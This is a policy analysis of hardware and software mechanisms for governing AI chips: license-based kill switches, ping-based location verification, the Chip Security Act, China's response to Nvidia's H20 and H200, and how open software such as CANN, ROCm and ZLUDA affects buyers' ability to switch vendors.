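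Petrie calculates that a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 20 million licenses a day, or about 230 per second, if each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block needed two licenses a day. Ordinary servers could probably sign that many, but a long outage would stop every chip, including those of honest customers. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days and emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or carrying them in on a storage device. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign the licenses, the chips would never work again.

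*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this design with two others. The first puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker has only one thing to defeat, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip. The second adapts the H100's existing performance counters. It would be the cheapest option, but the counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined attacker. He suggests using it for domestic rules, where the companies running the chips cooperate.

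Ansari considers on-chip metering in general plausible but says it has no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. By that estimate, if a vendor started in January 2027, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. The estimate dates from January 2024, and AI may since have shortened the design work, but operators will still take years to replace their old chips. Petrie's firmware could arrive much sooner because it uses parts that chips already have, but it would also be less secure for that reason.

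### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require vendors and exporters to find out where chips are, but probably not to disable them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines a security mechanism broadly enough to include periodic visits to the buyer's site. According to Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the main provisions, the Commerce Department would choose among visits, pings and other methods. If the department decided that inspections were enough, a vendor could comply without changing its chips.

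Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An operator who knows the date could move incriminating equipment, or bring borrowed chips back, before the inspectors arrive.

The duty to report may matter more than the definition. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country, with reasonable time allowed for repairs. The rule would also cover signs of tampering. Nvidia can currently decide for itself what to do about chips that stop reporting under Fleet Intelligence, but the Act would require someone to tell the government. The chips would keep running in the meantime.

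The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, though the committee made this optional rather than mandatory. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones perhaps not until December 2030. The original version, from May 2025, gave the department 180 days for the first mechanisms.

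*The Chip Security Act*, an online reply to critics by supporters of the bill, quotes the bill's clause on kill switches. Under that clause, nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The quoted words only prevent the Act from requiring a kill switch and leave Nvidia free to build one, though the supporters call them an explicit ban. The quotation comes from a version older than the one the committee passed in March, so the final text may differ.

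If the clause survives, the department could not use the Act to impose Petrie's licenses, because a chip stops working when its license runs out. The department could presumably require attestation and pings. It is less clear whether it could require vendors to withhold updates from chips that fail those checks, since a chip with an old driver can still do everything it could before.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and House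 and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relaying Bloomberg). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. As of December 4, though, the final text had not been released and neither chamber had voted on it.

### Whether location checks would work

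In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America. The Act's supporters also say that Nvidia has described location software as "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already work on the H100.

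Success with pings on a few H100s does not show how well they would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to mislead the government. Supporters say pings can place a chip within about 50 miles. A single server could prove this only if it received a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to answer, so it would have to be close to the data center. The alternative is to use several servers whose ranges overlap in only a small area.

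A less accurate location check would be enough in many places, but not everywhere. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that a chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Hanoi, that area includes much of southern China, and some of the smuggled shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam.

Data centers that keep their chips off the internet cannot answer pings. The Act would let them use inspections instead, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. This exception is sensible for legitimate secure sites, but BIS would have to watch for smugglers who claimed to run such a site.

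CSET published the most thorough assessment of these methods in September 2026. Its researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory management software, and three ways of locating a chip remotely: GPS, the networks it connects to, and pings. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four requirements. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

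That could be a problem for Fleet Intelligence, which, as Nvidia describes it, has a lot in common with the inventory software that CSET rejected, although attestation makes it harder to lie about a chip's identity. CSET also wants an independent organization with BIS certification to run the servers that send the pings, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence itself and earns money from every chip it sells, including those that smugglers buy.

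The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result depends on the researchers' assumptions about smugglers and the cost of inspections, but no combination they tried favored inspections. CSET still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious pings, because someone has to check in person.

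Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the company that uses them. If each owner had to report separately, a smuggler in the middle could fail to report. CSET would therefore make one organization (BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party) responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several sales. The committee's version of the Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a similar record of exported chips and their users.

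CSET expects all this to come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and thinks policymakers should weigh the weaknesses of location checks before going ahead. Feldgoise said the extra expense would deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many. CSET thinks BIS should at first accept any method that meets the four requirements, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

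Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. The kill-switch clause would not block this bill, because it limits only how people interpret the Chip Security Act. But if the check took place only when a chip tried to connect to a network, an operator might avoid it by keeping a cluster offline.

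## Does using this leverage drive users to other chips and open software?

A vendor has software leverage only over operators who need its software, and each condition it attaches gives them a reason to look for alternatives. If enough of them switched to other chips, the rule would cover a shrinking share of the world's AI computing. Nvidia and some policy analysts make this argument against chip controls. China is the clearest test case, but the evidence there is ambiguous. In 2025 Chinese officials asked whether outsiders could track Nvidia's chips and switch them off, and legal sales in China later almost stopped. However, the government had other reasons to want Nvidia out, and buyers in China still pay smugglers far above list price for its chips.

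### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, arguing that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Hospitals use Nvidia's GPUs in MRI machines and airports use them in radar systems, so the damage could be serious. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

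The main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. It encrypted communications but left the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence.

The comparison with Clipper fits some controls better than others. Clipper required someone to store a secret for every user's chip. Petrie's circuit-level licenses store no secret on the chip, but Reber's worry about a single point of failure still applies because every chip depends on the licensing servers. Nvidia's signing key is already a kind of single point of failure, but owners can refuse to install new firmware, whereas they can't stop a license from expiring.

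A location check cannot stop a chip, so most of these security objections don't apply to it. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia still treats tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because either could make overseas customers distrust its chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank, warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may look for suppliers whose chips come without American oversight. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because of US control through its software. (Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the software.)

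The direct cost of a location check is too small to drive anyone away. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and the servers that send the pings $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is at most $13.50 per chip in the first year. A customer who left would do so because of what the check revealed or what the US government might demand next.

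Reber approved of monitoring software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent", and Fleet Intelligence fit that description while it was optional. Martin reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to run it, so any that don't consent would have to buy elsewhere. It is too early to know whether any will. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent in a year, but that was before it announced the requirement.

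### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said on television on July 15 that the chip was only America's "fourth best" and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Tom's Hardware.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that on July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals to track exported chips (the Chip Security Act had been introduced two months earlier). It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had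 no backdoors.

The regulator's statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, refers to "serious security issues" but describes no particular flaw in the H20. Nvidia therefore lost trust over a feature that no one has shown the chip had. This supports the view that even discussing controls can put buyers off, and suggests that refusing to build them would not necessarily win the trust back.

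Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities then sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Fear of a kill switch may have been one motive, but Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* relays a Financial Times report that three Chinese agencies stepped up the pressure because they found Lutnick's remarks "insulting".

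Chinese companies were less eager to leave Nvidia. TechRadar reported that China's large technology companies hesitated to give up its chips for weaker ones. Nvidia evidently expected plenty of customers, since it had reportedly just ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

### What Chinese buyers did next

The same pattern continued with the H200, a much faster chip. In February 2026, Nvidia got a US license to ship a small number to China, on condition that each chip was inspected in the United States and subject to a 25 percent duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Beijing would not approve the sales. The Daily Upside reported that Beijing wanted to help Huawei and other domestic chipmakers,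 and that it also blocked a gaming card Nvidia had designed for China. Security was again a concern, as Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through US territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

Some Chinese companies bought the H200 as soon as they could. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what Washington allowed each Chinese company, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). These sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue that quarter. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that Nvidia said on November 17 it would stop shipping the licensed chips to China.

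The Chinese government turned away from Nvidia's chips far more decisively than the companies that use them did. Its policy was also much older than the talk of kill switches, so the tracking proposals gave Beijing a good public argument for something it already wanted to do. ifeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) traces China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Huawei had announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018.

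But this reply doesn't fully answer the argument, because the 2019 blacklisting itself used Huawei's dependence on American suppliers. It cut the company off from their products, including Google's apps for Huawei phones, and Huawei responded by building replacements. Losing a supplier overnight is a much stronger reason to leave than having to answer a ping. If the United States wants to keep customers dependent, it probably matters a lot how mild the condition is.

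Demand for smuggled chips is strong evidence that Chinese buyers still prefer Nvidia's hardware. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were "still far better than anything that China can produce domestically". *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Huang acknowledged this to Congress in December 2026. But these buyers pay nearly twice the US list price for chips that work without a license or a location check, so the price is weak evidence of what they would pay for a chip that needs a license someone in Washington could allow to expire.

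Customers in other countries may now have more choice. On November 30, 2026, the day Nvidia announced its monitoring requirement, Huawei began selling computing time on its Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Buying this time would be risky because the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export rules.

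### Huawei's CANN

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It connects frameworks such as PyTorch to Ascend chips, and includes a compiler, math routines, a communication library and Ascend C, a language for writing programs that run on the chip. For years, far fewer programmers knew CANN than knew CUDA, and CANN's users depended on Huawei to fix its faults.

In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source. It later clarified that it would open the compiler's interfaces and publish the source code of most of the rest. By October 2026 a technical committee and special-interest groups were running the project, and companies and universities were taking part, according to China Youth Net's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026). Developers can write and test Ascend programs on free cloud machines, so students can learn without owning a chip. An AI assistant called CANNBot helps them write,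 debug and speed up code. The article is promotional and gives no figures for how many outsiders contribute.

Huawei has had outside help from DeepSeek, which is known for getting unusual speed out of its hardware. Uko (2026) reported on October 1, in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, that the two companies had published computing and communication libraries built on CANN, along with Ascend support for the TileLang compiler. Programmers can now use TileLang to write for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, although the fastest version for each will still need separate tuning.

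### AMD's ROCm and software that hides the chip

AMD has kept its ROCm software much closer to CUDA. Its programming language, HIP, copies CUDA's structure so closely that much of the work of converting CUDA code is renaming. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the chip, becomes `hipMalloc`. AMD provides a tool that makes such changes automatically.

The remaining work is to handle differences that renaming does not fix. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center chips use groups of 64. A routine written to add up one number from each thread in a group of 32 may run on an AMD chip without an error but return the wrong sum. Developers must also remove any PTX instructions written into the program. Anthropic's AI did this kind of work for the MI355X in days.

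PyTorch spares most researchers this work, and DeepSeek has done the same for people who run its models. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) describes DeepInfer, which DeepSeek released on October 20 and uses for its own service. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that more than ten chipmakers were ready to run the Chinese company SenseTime's latest model on the day it came out. In each case somebody still had to write fast programs for every kind of chip, but when they publish the code, the next company can switch without repeating the work.

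### What moving cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek never completed a successful run in its first serious attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Chinese authorities had urged the company to use the chips for its next model. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the model. The trouble reportedly delayed the model by months. DeepSeek had these problems despite having some of the best engineers in the field, Huawei's full cooperation and a government that wanted it to succeed.

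Running models has gone much better. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its public V4.1 Flash service on Ascend 950 chips. ifeng reported that, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, half of all replies began within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second. A chip could not process that much text from scratch in that time, so DeepSeek presumably stores and reuses the results of processing earlier parts of a conversation.

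Chu reports that each Ascend card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. A card that sustained that rate all year would bring in about $154,000, which suggests the service makes commercial sense. DeepSeek calls the results "first-tier" by world standards, but the figures include no comparison with an Nvidia chip running the same model. The published version handles only offline jobs, so a company would have to add to it to run a live service.

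Running a model was easier to move to Huawei's chips than training one, partly because of the hardware. By Huawei's announced specifications, the Ascend 950DT has about half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 but does less than a quarter as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. That makes it better suited to running a model than to training one, which needs far more arithmetic and thousands of chips working together for weeks.

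Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is possible. The company reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of them. But Huawei wrote all the software and could ask the chip's designers about any fault.

DeepSeek has not published what the move cost in money or staff time. A simple formula shows which costs matter most to a buyer who is deciding whether to put up with a condition on Nvidia's chips. Let $P$ be the price of an Nvidia chip, $P_a$ the price of the alternative, $s$ its speed as a share of Nvidia's, $M$ the cost of moving the software and $N$ the number of Nvidia chips the buyer would otherwise need. On cost alone, the buyer should stay with Nvidia as long as the condition costs less per chip than

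$$c^* = \frac{P_a}{s} - P + \frac{M}{N}$$

Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $30,000, an alternative costs $20,000, and a buyer needs 10,000 Nvidia chips. The prices and moving costs are illustrative.

| Speed of the alternative | $c^*$ if moving costs $50 million | $c^*$ if AI cuts that to $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of Nvidia's | $15,000 | $10,500 |
| 60% of Nvidia's | $8,300 | $3,800 |

Cheaper programming lowers the barrier by $4,500 per chip, and a modest improvement in the rival chip lowers it by about $6,700. If both happen, a buyer might leave over a fairly small risk. If the buyer thinks a kill switch has a 13 percent chance of making a $30,000 chip worthless, the expected cost is $3,900, just above the limit in the bottom right of the table. A $13.50 location check is far below that limit. The formula leaves out electricity and assumes that the buyer can get as many rival chips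 as it wants, which Huawei's limited production makes doubtful.

### Translation layers and Nvidia's license

A company that has only the compiled version of a CUDA program cannot rename its functions and recompile it. ZLUDA, an open-source project, lets such programs run on AMD's chips. It replaces CUDA's driver library, so it receives the requests that the program would otherwise send to Nvidia's software. ZLUDA translates the program's PTX into AMD machine code and passes the other requests to AMD's software. The program can fail if it calls a function that ZLUDA does not yet support.

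SCALE, a compiler made by the British company Spectral Compute, compiles ordinary CUDA source code into machine code for AMD's chips, so programmers can keep one version of their program for both Nvidia and AMD chips. It replaces Nvidia's compiler and is not strictly a translation layer, though people often mention it alongside translation layers.

Nvidia's CUDA license forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024), Nvidia had included this clause in its online terms since 2021 and later added it to the license text installed with CUDA 11.6 and newer versions.

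The clause appears to cover ZLUDA when it translates a program built with Nvidia's compiler. It doesn't seem to cover SCALE, which starts from the programmer's own source code, and Tom's Hardware notes that recompiling CUDA programs for other chips remains legal. MUSIFY, a tool from the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, may or may not be covered. *Nvidia’s move to curb use of CUDA exposes China’s weak link* reported in 2024 that several Chinese developers said the clause could affect Chinese companies that use CUDA code on their own chips.

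It is unclear whether Nvidia has ever enforced the clause. No lawsuit over it seems to have become public, but Nvidia could have sent warnings privately, and some companies may have avoided translation layers to be safe. ZLUDA's developer had to withdraw much of its code in 2024, but at the request of AMD, which had paid for the work. The developer then found another backer and started rebuilding.

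The clause probably matters less now that AI can convert a program's source code for another chip in days. It still protects Nvidia when a buyer depends on old commercial software and cannot get its source code.

### Buying a governed chip and making it obey

CUDA's popularity mainly influences which chips people buy, though it is often treated as if it gave the United States control over Nvidia's chips. A company with years of CUDA code has a good reason to buy Nvidia's next chip, and will probably accept a location check if that chip has one. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that America does best when the world builds its AI on American technology (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*), and CUDA helps bring that about.

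Once the company has the chip, its CUDA code does nothing to enforce the rule. The same program runs equally well on a registered H100 in Singapore and a smuggled one in Shenzhen. CUDA's popularity makes smuggled chips more valuable because the buyer's existing code works on them.

Open software can weaken either effect, and usually not both.

| Software | Does it help a buyer move to another vendor's chips? | Can it remove a check from a governed chip? |
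|---|---|---|
| PyTorch or DeepInfer | Yes | No |
| ZLUDA or SCALE | Yes, to AMD | No |
| CANN | Yes, to Huawei | No, but US rules cannot reach into Huawei's firmware |
| ROCm | Yes, to AMD | Yes, if AMD put the check in the driver or libraries; no, if it is in signed firmware |
| An open user-mode driver for Nvidia's chips | No | Only if the check is in the software it replaces |

A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD stops using CUDA but remains within reach of American law, and AMD could put the same check in its own firmware. A buyer who switches to Huawei gets chips that are entirely outside American control, regardless of how much of Huawei's CANN software is open.

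AMD lacks some of Nvidia's leverage because it publishes ROCm's source code, so it cannot easily withhold a new version from operators it wants to punish. If it stopped publishing, others could continue developing the last release, although they would need AMD's firmware to support its next chips. AMD would also find it hard to make its chips reject unapproved drivers, as Nvidia did to enforce its mining limit. Linux distributors and researchers build their own versions of AMD's driver, and if its chips refused those versions, the stack would no longer be open in any useful sense.

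A check in signed firmware would survive, but it would still need some help from software on the host. GPU firmware normally has no internet connection, so the driver or another host program has to relay the server's ping and the chip's answer. An operator who can rewrite the driver can make it drop those messages but can't forge the chip's signed answer. Dropping them would be enough to avoid an ordinary location check until someone investigated, but not to get around a usage license. The same is true of Nvidia's chips, since Nvidia publishes its kernel driver too.
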